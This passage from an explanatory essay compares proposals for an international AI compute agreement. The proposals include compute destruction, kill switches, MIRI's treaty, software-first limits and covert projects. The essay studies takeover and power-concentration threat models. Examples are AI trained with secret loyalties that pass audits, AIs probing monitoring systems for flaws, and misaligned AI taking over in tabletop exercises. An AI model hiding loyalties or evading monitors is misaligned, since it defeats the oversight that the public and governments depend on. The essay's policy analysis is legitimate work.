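| 7 days | 1.3% larger | 18% larger | 128 times as large |
| 7 hours | 0.06% larger | 0.7% larger | 22% larger |

Plan A's scenario holds economic growth to about one doubling a year, and at that pace a week's lead hardly matters. Doubling in a day is far beyond anything industry can do today, but Davidson and colleagues mention it as a possible upper limit because fruit flies can multiply at about that speed. However, they point out that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that general-purpose chips might take longer to make.

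A country that won a very short race by a few hours would have little chance of outgrowing its rival and would have to rely on sabotage or threats. In a slower race with the same split of compute, the winner would be months ahead, which could be enough time to build new weapons or a much larger industry.

These comparisons assume that the rival keeps sprinting. If it stops because it fears losing control of its AI or because of a successful cyberattack, the leader could have a lead of years instead of hours. Even a brief technical lead could become decisive if the leader used it to prevent anyone else from finishing.

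### The sceptics' case

Some people doubt that even a long lead would bring such power. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy Lee reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to take over the world. Lee accepts that AI may surpass people fairly soon, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate what intelligence can achieve by itself.

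Lee's main argument is that living organisms, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict fully, however clever. People make progress in such areas through experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. Chess, where AI has beaten the best players for decades, is a poor guide because both players see the whole board and start with equal pieces. Lee argues that a rogue AI, by contrast, would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it was trying to defeat.

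The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs were brilliant, but political leaders controlled the money, factories and armed forces, so the bombs increased the leaders' power rather than the scientists'. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with no resources could seize power. It is less reassuring when a government sprints to obedient superintelligence, because the government already has an army and an industrial base. In Plan A's scenario, it would also have an enormous number of robots by 2040.

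Lee also expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rivals to release similar AI within months. The best AI would then face "humans advised by the second-best AI". How much the second-best AI could help depends on how far behind it is. A lag of a few months may make little difference if AI improves slowly. But if one country finishes a 15-day sprint while everyone else is still using the AI that the agreement allowed, the whole intelligence explosion could happen well within those months. The second-best AI would be a much better defence if another country started sprinting within days.

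An earlier Understanding AI article predicted "a pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than a single AI taking over the world. After Plan A appeared, Lee described a deep divide between people like himself and those who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark and admits he has not found an argument that convinces sceptics like Lee.

But a country may need far less than omnipotence to gain a decisive advantage. If it could disable its rivals' data centres and protect its own, it could keep improving its AI while its rivals fell further behind. Lee's doubts apply less strongly to cyberattacks than to new weapons and rapid industrial growth, which require physical tests.

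One of Mowshowitz's readers, who works on deploying AI in companies, says that liability, procurement, unwritten knowledge and slow organisations limit AI's effect on the economy, and doubts that more intelligence alone can remove these obstacles. This is a good reason to expect slower growth in peacetime. In a war or a coup, leaders could ignore liability and procurement rules, but they would still lack the unwritten knowledge.

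### Seizing power at home

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep offices running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In the 2025 Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without that cooperation, including in established democracies.

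A head of government or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. The people who build an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty, training it to serve them while it appears to serve the public. Military robots could pass security tests and still take part in a coup later. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup.

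All of these dangers grow as a sprint gets shorter. If two countries sprint, extra compute speeds up both, but it doesn't speed up court hearings or elections. A legislature that needs 60 days to investigate a secret project and pass a law could do so six times during a year-long sprint. In a 15-day sprint, the project would finish while the legislature was still early in its investigation.

The leader would also have a larger advantage over its own citizens than over a rival country. Its citizens would still be using the AI that the agreement allowed, which is where the sprint started. They would therefore be a whole sprint behind, while a rival country with 20 units of compute to the leader's 35 would be about a third of a sprint behind.

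If a government took over every data centre in the country to sprint faster, a single chain of command would control AI that several companies had previously run. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of the project that wins an intelligence explosion could use its AI to stage a coup. If their country already had a decisive advantage over all others, a successful coup would give those few people power over the whole world.

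*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against such misuse, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to the most advanced AI for more than one institution. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one developer's AI can't affect every system. Most of these measures would have to be in place before an agreement failed. During a sprint, auditors would have as little time as safety reviewers to examine each new model, and a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next if nobody found it.

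Some critics see the agreement itself as the greater threat to freedom. In comments that Mowshowitz discusses, the writer Ramez Naam says Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and limit government searches. Naam accepts that the plan's aims are anti-authoritarian but calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". He wants power to stay divided between private actors and governments. Mowshowitz replies that democracies already restrict people far more in other areas, and that equating controls on compute with the worst governments in history is unreasonable.

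Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, understands why people distrust a plan that needs so much government control. But he points out that many of them overlook how strongly superintelligence itself could concentrate power. He also thinks the design of a pause matters, because a government that can only stop AI for everyone, including itself, has less power over its opponents than one that can cut off just the people it dislikes.

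### Software explosions and hardware explosions

Who gains power also depends on what drives an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues distinguish explosions driven by better software alone, by better software and better chip designs, and by both plus robots that build more chips. The table shows who would control each one.

| What drives the explosion | Main delays | Who controls it | Concentration of power |
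|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Months to train new models | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States | Potentially very high |
| Better software and chip designs | Many months to produce new chips | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower |
| Better software, better chip designs and more chips | Years to build new factories | Also the owners of mines, power plants and other industry, including in China and the Gulf states | Lowest |

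A country can try to win a software explosion with the chips it already has. An explosion that depends on new chips and factories needs the help of many companies and countries, each of which can demand something in return. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could gain leverage by refusing to export those machines in a contest that lasted years, but a refusal would make no difference in a 15-day sprint, because nobody could build and equip a new factory in time.

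While the Plan A deal held, AI would improve mainly because countries built more chips, and power would gradually spread to more countries. If the deal failed, the defector would rely on software improvements and the chips it already owned. Years of power spreading could therefore end in the kind of intelligence explosion that concentrates power the most.

The software explosion could also stop early. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that it would slow after about three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about three years of recent progress. Further gains would then depend on better chips and more factories. The winner of the sprint would have better AI than anyone else, but not full superintelligence, and its rivals would have months or years to respond. Suppliers such as the Netherlands would regain influence, and a country with a strong industrial base and few obstacles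 to construction could overtake the early leader.

### More countries that could win

Plan A is meant to let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI, so that no single project gets far ahead. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, praises the plan's openness about research in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Barak contrasts this openness with the idea that safety means keeping information and advanced models inside AI companies, governments and a few chosen partners.

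To have a decisive strategic advantage, a country must be ahead of every rival, so its lead over the closest one matters most. If five countries had equal compute and software and started sprinting at the same time, none would gain a lead from its chips. The others could also join forces against the first to finish.

But the same spread of chips and algorithms would increase the number of actors that could defect, which Forethought treats as a separate problem from the speed of an intelligence explosion. By 2040, a country with 1% of the world's compute would have a hundred times as much as the whole world had in 2030. It could make progress in about two weeks that would once have taken a year, while the United States would need about a day.

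Such a country would lose an open race by a wide margin. It could win only if the larger countries failed to notice its sprint or failed to respond. The spread of compute therefore creates more possible secret defectors than plausible winners of an open race, and reliable monitoring becomes more important as more countries catch up.

Secret research would reduce the number of contenders, but it could also make cheating easier for the rest. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, one reader proposed that only people with security clearances should learn advanced methods, and that Chinese officials should work inside American AI companies and American officials inside Chinese ones. Another replied that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each government would know it and could use it without the other finding out. The deal would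 then survive only if each government feared losing control enough not to build the AI, even though its rival might be building it.

### China and the United States

Davidson's other main objection to Plan A is that it would strengthen China. Forethought argues that the plan would reduce the United States' current clear lead in compute and eliminate its clear lead in algorithms. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would be much more likely to win than it is today.

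Even if both sides lost the chips they had built under the agreement, China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks China could very plausibly dominate because it has more industrial capacity than the United States. He expects a decisive advantage for China would probably lead to one dictator ruling the world, which he considers the worst possible concentration of power. He does not regard the objection as decisive, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the chance of Chinese domination. He would prefer a version that keeps the balance closer to today's.

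In an essay about 2028, when it expects AI to have become transformative, Anthropic argues for keeping an American lead. It considers chips the most important ingredient and says US export controls have been very successful at limiting China's supply. It says Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones because of their talent, loopholes in the controls, and the illicit extraction of American companies' innovations. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

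Chinese leaders have reason to fear that the United States would win a sprint. With the compute shares that Plan A gives for the period before the deal, the United States would finish a year-long race four years ahead of China, a lead long enough to try almost any route to domination. An agreement that froze those shares would leave China exposed to that danger indefinitely. People in other countries might not want to depend on the good intentions of either government.

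An American victory could also end in rule by a few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* is largely about this danger in democracies. Davidson's special concern about China makes sense if independent courts, elections and a free press would help restrain a victorious American government. China's one-party system has fewer such restraints. But American institutions would need time to act, and a very short sprint would give them little.

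The main reply to Davidson is that a deal may be impossible unless China gains ground on the United States. According to Mowshowitz, the commentator Yishan thinks China might accept equality in AI, but not permanent American superiority. Another commentator, Prakash, also expects China to refuse to stay behind and the United States to insist on staying ahead. Both are outside observers who don't speak for China's government.

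Mowshowitz suspects that if they are right, no deal would satisfy both sides unless the United States got a lot in return for giving up its lead. He still thinks an agreement could be possible if both governments were frightened enough, because peace treaties have often seemed impossible until the parties signed them. He says he would be "100% fine" with giving up half of everything humanity could ever reach in space, but acknowledges that others might not be.

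Plan A's split of compute is a compromise between these positions. In 2040, China would have the same published algorithms as the United States but only 57% as much compute. Davidson worries that this would bring China too close, while Chinese leaders who insisted on equality might reject it.

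## Destroying the compute or never building it

The AI Futures Project wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, to keep the chips that Plan A allows from speeding up a sprint. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it and leans towards limiting the number of chips from the start.

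### How the destruction would work

Under Plan A, the United States builds almost all its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its own in Canada, on the US border. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that each country could then seize the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. He expects the people inside to destroy their own chips before they can be captured, leaving neither side with them.

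Attacks on either country's home territory would be far more dangerous. If China had to fire missiles at northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the conflict could easily become a world war. One of Plan A's authors also warns against building the data centres far from the rival, because the two sides might then fight over them, one side might defend its own, or neither might bother to destroy them.

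The chips would also have a kill switch. American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would need similar messages from the United States. Either country could shut down the other's chips without bloodshed by withholding the messages. Kokotajlo recommends using both the kill switch and troops near a border, because an engineer might find a way around the kill switch, and troops are a crude safeguard but hard to fool.

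In one possible breakdown, an American company in Mongolia starts letting its AI improve itself. Chinese researchers notice this in the public research logs, and China asks the American regulator to stop the work. The regulator refuses, even when China threatens tariffs. China then stops sending the messages, and its troops cross the border to make sure the chips are disabled. The United States does the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Each country now has only the chips in a reserve that the two sides agreed on in advance.

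Destroying the chips would not be enough, because a country with working chip factories could soon replace them, and a country with billions of robots could soon rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore confines the factories and the robots to special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

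Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to all this. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Plan A treats them as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out. Kokotajlo says other countries could serve as hosts instead, and that a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might welcome the money, a share in the data centres and some influence over AI. But the hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips, and he thinks disputes over who should have that power could plausibly prevent a good deal.

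### What the two sides would have left

Plan A calls the protected reserve "cold storage". It matches the amount of compute each country had before the deal, so countries' shares of the reserve differ greatly from their shares of compute in 2040.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Compute in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

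If the world's stock of compute had grown ten-thousandfold, the United States would keep only 1/4,400 of its compute and China only 1/25,000. The American advantage would rise from less than twofold to tenfold. With 2030 software, the stretch to superintelligence would again take the United States a year instead of about 25 hours, and it would take China about five years instead of a day and a half. Better software would shorten both times, because both countries would keep what they had learned during the deal.

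The reserve could also grow without threatening anyone. One of Plan A's authors suggests adding models built by safer but less efficient methods, along with chips that can run only those models. Some useful AI would then survive a breakdown.

Almost all the other chips would have to be destroyed. The next table shows how long a sprint that would have taken one year in 2030 would take if different fractions of the chips were destroyed, assuming that ten times the compute makes progress five times as fast and that one developer controls all the surviving chips.

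| Share of the world's compute destroyed | Sprint in 2033 | Sprint in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 90% | 73 days | 3 days |
| 99% | 1 year (only the reserve survives) | 15 days |
| 99.9% | – | 73 days |
| 99.99% | – | 1 year (only the reserve survives) |

In 2040, an attack that destroyed 99% of the chips would only bring back the conditions of 2033. The longer the deal lasted, the more thorough the destruction would need to be.

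### Sabotage without a deal

Mowshowitz describes compute destruction as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, if a government sees a rival making a bid for dominance through AI, it sabotages the rival's project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. Fear of sabotage should then discourage such bids. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrence could be stable if governments maintained it carefully. They recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, make them more transparent and tell each other how they would escalate.

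MAIM requires no treaty, so governments could use it today or after Plan A collapsed. But they would not have agreed beforehand on what counts as a dangerous project, and the targets would usually be on the rival's soil. A successful saboteur might also keep all its own chips, which makes an attack more tempting than under Plan A, where a country that attacks can expect to lose its own new data centres.

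MAIM would also do less about a compute overhang than destroying compute would. If Chinese sabotage ruined one American training run in 2040, the United States could start again with its remaining chips, and a day later the danger might be as great as before. Destroying compute would slow down every later project as well as the current one.

### Acting in time

Davidson sees three challenges for compute destruction: detecting a breach quickly, destroying the chips quickly, and choosing to destroy them at all.

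Late detection would do lasting harm even if the defector's chips were destroyed before the sprint ended. According to Forethought, a defector could back up its newest model weights and algorithms somewhere safe throughout the sprint. If China destroyed the American data centres halfway through, the United States would still have those backups, which would represent about five years of progress at recent rates, and would start the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. A well-prepared defector would also be ready to strike the other side's data centres as soon as anyone noticed the sprint.

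Millions of expert-level AIs could help a defector search the monitoring system for flaws. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere have guardrails against such work, but admits this is tricky because people need to study the same flaws to fix them.

Kokotajlo relies on rivals to read Plan A's open research logs, and he expects them to notice a breach much sooner than monthly inspectors or a few officials would. A company could wait until the inspectors had left, and the officials might mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research.

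Experts who see the same logs may still disagree about what they mean. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the blogger 1a3orn contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. Deterrence would be much weaker if governments had to wait for a divided panel of experts to agree that a launch had probably happened. A sprint that used half of all chips for capabilities research might be unmistakable, but experts could disagree about whether a new training method would start an intelligence explosion.

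Once China decided to act, the kill switch could stop the chips almost immediately, unless the United States had secretly disabled it. Troops would then have to destroy the chips. Davidson warns that a defector might disrupt the rival's military operations and fly in soldiers to defend its data centres. He suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own sites. The ban would make a surprise defence harder, though a government planning a sprint might risk breaking that rule too.

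More participants would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could even start a sprint together that the United States could not stop.

### Whether anyone would do it

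Davidson worries most that the victim of a breach might not choose to destroy the compute. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would discourage the victim from responding. If the United States began a sprint, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and join the race. Forethought points out that destruction wouldn't help China win either, because its share of the remaining compute would fall and the United States would keep its latest models.

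The invented scores from the earlier game about breaking the agreement can show how much the cost matters. Winning a race scores 100, losing it 20 and losing control of AI 0. If China could join the race with an even chance of winning, and p is the risk of losing control, racing would be worth:

(1 − p) × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 60(1 − p)

In that game, stopping a rival's sprint scored 50, but this didn't include the loss of China's own data centres, factories and robots. The table shows how much China would have to fear losing control before destruction became the better choice.

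| Score for destroying the compute | Risk of losing control above which China should do it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 83% |

As more of the economy came to depend on AI, the score for destruction would fall, so China would need to be more afraid before it acted. By the late 2030s, most Americans would depend on their dividend from an economy run by AI and robots. A government that destroyed such an economy would certainly and immediately harm its citizens to prevent a danger that many of them might not believe in. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

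A country that expected to lose the race would choose destruction at a lower level of risk. If China had only a 10% chance of winning, racing would be worth 28(1 − p), and destruction, with a score of 20, would be better once the risk p exceeded 29%. But destruction might score lower if the United States had already moved its best models to safety.

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the compute would cause enormous losses and thinks it should, because governments might otherwise threaten it over a tariff. He wants it to be a last resort that a major power would use only if it expected something worse, such as a rival about to conquer the world. Governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. In his example, a company develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which would also break many existing safety methods, and other governments might respond by restricting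 trade or excluding the company's country from the Olympics.

Kokotajlo also accepts that the threat could fail. In one case he describes, a new American president favours faster AI, and companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence through recent safety research. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine, so they don't destroy their own economies to stop it. If the companies are wrong, people could lose control of AI. Kokotajlo considers bad judgement by regulators the biggest danger in the plan. Even so, he thinks this outcome would be better than today's race, because governments would have had several years to study AI and question the companies' arguments.

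This reply is persuasive for people who think today's race is very likely to end in disaster. For others, whether the deal reduces risk depends on how often destruction would work. In the earlier example, a deal with a 25% chance of collapse raised the optimist's overall risk from 10% to 14%. If successful destruction returned the risk to 10%, it would have to work in at least 40% of collapses for the optimist to benefit from the deal. This calculation leaves out the harm from the destruction itself and from any war it started.

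Governments might also refuse to create the threat. 1a3orn argues that leaders in Beijing and Washington would be putting their economies at the mercy of their greatest rival, which could exploit this for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the American economy depended more on AI chips than the Chinese one, China could gain by destroying both countries' compute. An unstable American president might do it on impulse. 1a3orn would expect an agreement to include procedures for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules do. Plan A instead leaves disputes to bargaining and threats, which 1a3orn suggests would mean regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

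Kokotajlo replied that the project had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one that worked. He still thinks open research combined with compute destruction would significantly improve on the present situation. But the problem 1a3orn raised could also make the plan less likely to be adopted, since governments may not sign a deal that gives a rival this much power if they don't know how disputes will end.

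### Letting AI make the decision

To prevent hesitation, Davidson suggests automating the decision to strike as the overhang grows. Highly reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a breach, without human approval. This would make the threat much more credible, because a defector could no longer hope that the other side would be too frightened or too slow to act.

The same systems could also act on a false alarm. In the earlier monitoring example, the more accurate sensors gave a false alarm about once every 27 years. Human leaders could investigate it, but an automatic system would have about a 31% chance of destroying most of the physical economy by mistake within ten years. To reduce that chance to 1%, the sensors could make at most about one error in 360 million checks, compared with one in ten million in the example.

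Requiring two separate monitoring systems to agree would help. If each wrongly reported a breach once in 10,000 checks, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong at the same time once in 100 million checks, and the ten-year risk would be about 4%. But one software flaw could affect both systems, and a hacker, another government or a misaligned AI could fake a breach.

A Soviet early-warning system made this kind of mistake in September 1983, when it reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Automation would remove the person who can make that judgement. It would also put AI in charge of bombs under an agreement meant mainly to address the danger that people can't trust AI.

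Governments could instead automate only the kill switch. If the chips could start again once the messages resumed, a false alarm would set work back by hours, and people would still decide whether to destroy anything. If the breach were real, the chips would stay off while they decided. Mistakes would do far less damage under this version, but it would lose some of the deterrent effect and would fail if the defector had disabled the switch.

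### Slow progress through software

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, so that little overhang builds up, and to let AI improve slowly through better software. Better software makes AI more capable, but it speeds up the rest of a sprint less than extra chips would. In Davidson and Houlden's model, extended to growing compute, the speed of software progress scales with the level of software to the power of 0.05 and with compute to the power of 0.6. A hundredfold improvement in software makes further progress about 1.3 times as fast, while a hundredfold increase in compute makes it 16 times as fast. The first exponent is the small difference between two uncertain numbers, so it could be much higher, but the model supports Davidson's view that accumulating chips is more dangerous than accumulating better software.

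Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. He prefers Plan A partly because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent algorithms, so every later government would have to deal with any new method that turned out to be dangerous. He also suspects that much of the risk comes from changes in how AI works. A larger model of a familiar kind would be only slightly riskier than the last, but existing control methods might fail on a new design. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would also find it harder to use safer methods that need more compute.

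Readers of Forethought's critique objected that progress in software is less predictable, since someone could suddenly find a method that lets AI learn from far less data. They also objected that governments would have to decide which research to allow, and could end up in the same shouting match that 1a3orn fears under Plan A.

Davidson expects both plans to lead to neuralese eventually. Under Plan A, developers would use plenty of compute to build very capable AI that is easy to align, then let that AI develop neuralese. Under his alternative, they would start with less capable AI and develop neuralese with its help. Their AI assistants would be weaker, but they could stop more easily if something went wrong, because having fewer chips would make a sprint less tempting.

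One contributor to Plan A prefers a variant called "Plan A*", which keeps many of the plan's measures but relies mainly on restricting the supply of compute. Davidson wants governments to keep software progress slow, whereas Plan A* would slow it mainly through a shortage of chips. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It might work well if most new algorithms need large experiments. But if automated researchers can learn enough from small ones, algorithms could improve quickly despite the shortage, and governments would have few other ways to slow that progress.

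A milder rule would limit how companies use the chips they already have. Kokotajlo guesses that the leading companies use about half of their compute for research and training, and suggests that the United States require them to use 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks this could slow progress by 25% or 50% and would be easy to enforce. A company that broke the rule could immediately increase its research compute fivefold, which would make its progress about three times as fast. This overhang would be small compared with Plan A's, provided the total number of chips doesn't grow much.

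Crude limits on use can still go wrong. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises in which the players begin with a deal like Plan A. In one, governments restricted how much compute developers could use for AI without checking what they used it for. Safety research made little progress because few people could work with AI and the AIs couldn't do such research. After a couple of years, a new administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls that this happened roughly twice. Games are weak evidence about what governments would do, but the sequence is close to the one Davidson fears.

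### The MIRI researchers' agreement

Scher and colleagues would stop earlier than Plan A, before AI can automate AI research. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

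No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would typically need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A single cluster of that size would therefore pose little danger with today's methods, though someone might try to connect many of them.

Better methods could soon make these limits too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. After five years of this, a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 243 times as much compute. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They would have to watch only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the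 necessary skills.

The agreement would leave the overhang in place, because it allows existing chips to keep running today's AI and tracks new chips rather than forbidding them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out much faster with these chips than without them. They accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI and expect good monitoring to give others time to respond. Because the agreement would halt AI at a lower level than Plan A, a defector would also have more work to do before reaching superintelligence.

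Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a government that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. If it raced for superintelligence afterwards, the other members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. Unlike Plan A's arrangement, these measures would not require the other members to give up their own chips, which makes the threat more believable against a small country. But the United States or China could retaliate, and would probably ignore the 12-month rule if it had already decided to sprint.

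### Dismantling the supply chain

One commenter on Plan A proposes going further by destroying much of the existing stock of advanced chips, the most advanced chip factories, the machines that print the chips, and the equipment for making those machines. Governments would also break up the expert teams so that their knowledge disappeared. A commenter on Forethought's critique doubts that language models are about to cause an intelligence explosion but still thinks policy should focus on chips and factories, because a different kind of AI could one day use them.

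This is conceivable because the supply chain has few parts. MIRI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI chips in only a couple of plants, that ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them, and that three companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. Chips also wear out, so the remaining stock would shrink. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, leaving others plenty of time to intervene.

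A member of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but could leave the world exposed to a covert project with about 100,000 chips. By 2040, that project might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The other countries would have few chips and would still be negotiating how to restart AI development safely.

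### Why hidden chips matter more when legal chips are scarce

The covert Chinese project in Plan A's scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares it with a single legal project, assuming equal software and the same fivefold speedup from each tenfold increase in compute.

| H100-equivalents in the legal project | Hidden chips as a share of that | How much longer the covert project would take for the same work |
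|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.025% | 330 times |
| 20 million | 2.5% | 13 times |
| 1 million | 50% | 1.6 times |
| None | – | no legal project to compare |

The covert project works at the same speed in every row, but the world's ability to respond differs. If a legal project has thousands of times as much compute, it can develop AI very slowly and still stay ahead, so other governments will have more capable AI when the covert project finishes. If legal developers have few chips, or are not allowed to improve their AI at all, the covert project can eventually overtake everyone. Kokotajlo counts it as an advantage of Plan A over a complete shutdown that governments could adjust the pace of legal progress to stay ahead of any project they suspected.

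He also points out that people who fear tiny covert projects can't consistently feel relaxed about today's race. Anyone who thinks a few hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the leading companies, which have far more compute, to produce it in months.

The covert project would speed up if it could copy better software. One of Plan A's authors estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all AI progress if companies published their research, or 7% under very strict secrecy. This assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and the rest from training compute. If all of it came from algorithms and data, as in Davidson's alternative, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the figures would rise to 67% and 14%. A plan that limits compute but lets software improve would therefore reduce legal projects' lead and give covert projects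 better methods. Research bans, as in the MIRI agreement, would reduce leaks but also stop legal developers from moving ahead.

### Comparing the plans

| Plan | Overhang left behind | Exposure to covert projects | Safety of the AI produced | Ease of changing course | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A with compute destruction | Very large unless the destruction works | Lowest, because legal projects have far more compute | Probably highest | Hard, because governments would have to give up valuable chips | Growth at first, ruinous if a breach occurs |
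| Davidson's software-first plan | Small | High, because software leaks | Lower, because readable reasoning is harder to afford | Easy to add chips later, impossible to uninvent methods | High at once for the chip and data centre industries |
| Plan A* | Small | High, for the same reason | Lower, and less predictable | Much as in Davidson's plan | High at once |
| MIRI agreement | Moderate, and larger if chip production continues | Moderate if the research ban works | No more capable general AI to make safe | Easy to relax the limits | High, and includes limits on research |
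| Dismantling the supply chain | Almost none | High for any chips that stay hidden | No new frontier AI | Very slow, since rebuilding could take a decade or more | Highest |

A limit on compute would be expensive from the first day. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that America's biggest technology companies will spend around $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP, and that worldwide spending on data centres will be almost $1 trillion. A ban on construction would stop most of this investment. Plan A would let it continue, which makes the plan easier to begin but would require a later government to destroy compute worth far more.

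Destroying compute looks best if governments can detect a sprint within hours and would be willing to wreck their own economies to stop it. Technical work could make detection more reliable, but nobody can guarantee that leaders who may not take office for another decade will be willing. Plans that limit chips depend less on leaders' courage during a crisis and more on finding hidden chips and preventing leaks. Governments can work on those two tasks every year and correct their mistakes.

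This favours limiting compute at the start, at least for people who think a covert project would be slow or easy to find. Davidson is unsure whether it is safer for AI to improve through software or hardware, but gives another reason to start with software. If developers couldn't tell whether their neuralese models were aligned, governments could allow more chips and let AI improve through compute instead. A government that began with Plan A and then found it couldn't reliably detect a sprint would have to persuade people to destroy data centres and factories they relied on. Moving from software to hardware would also be slow, so governments might have to halt software progress while they waited for new chip factories.
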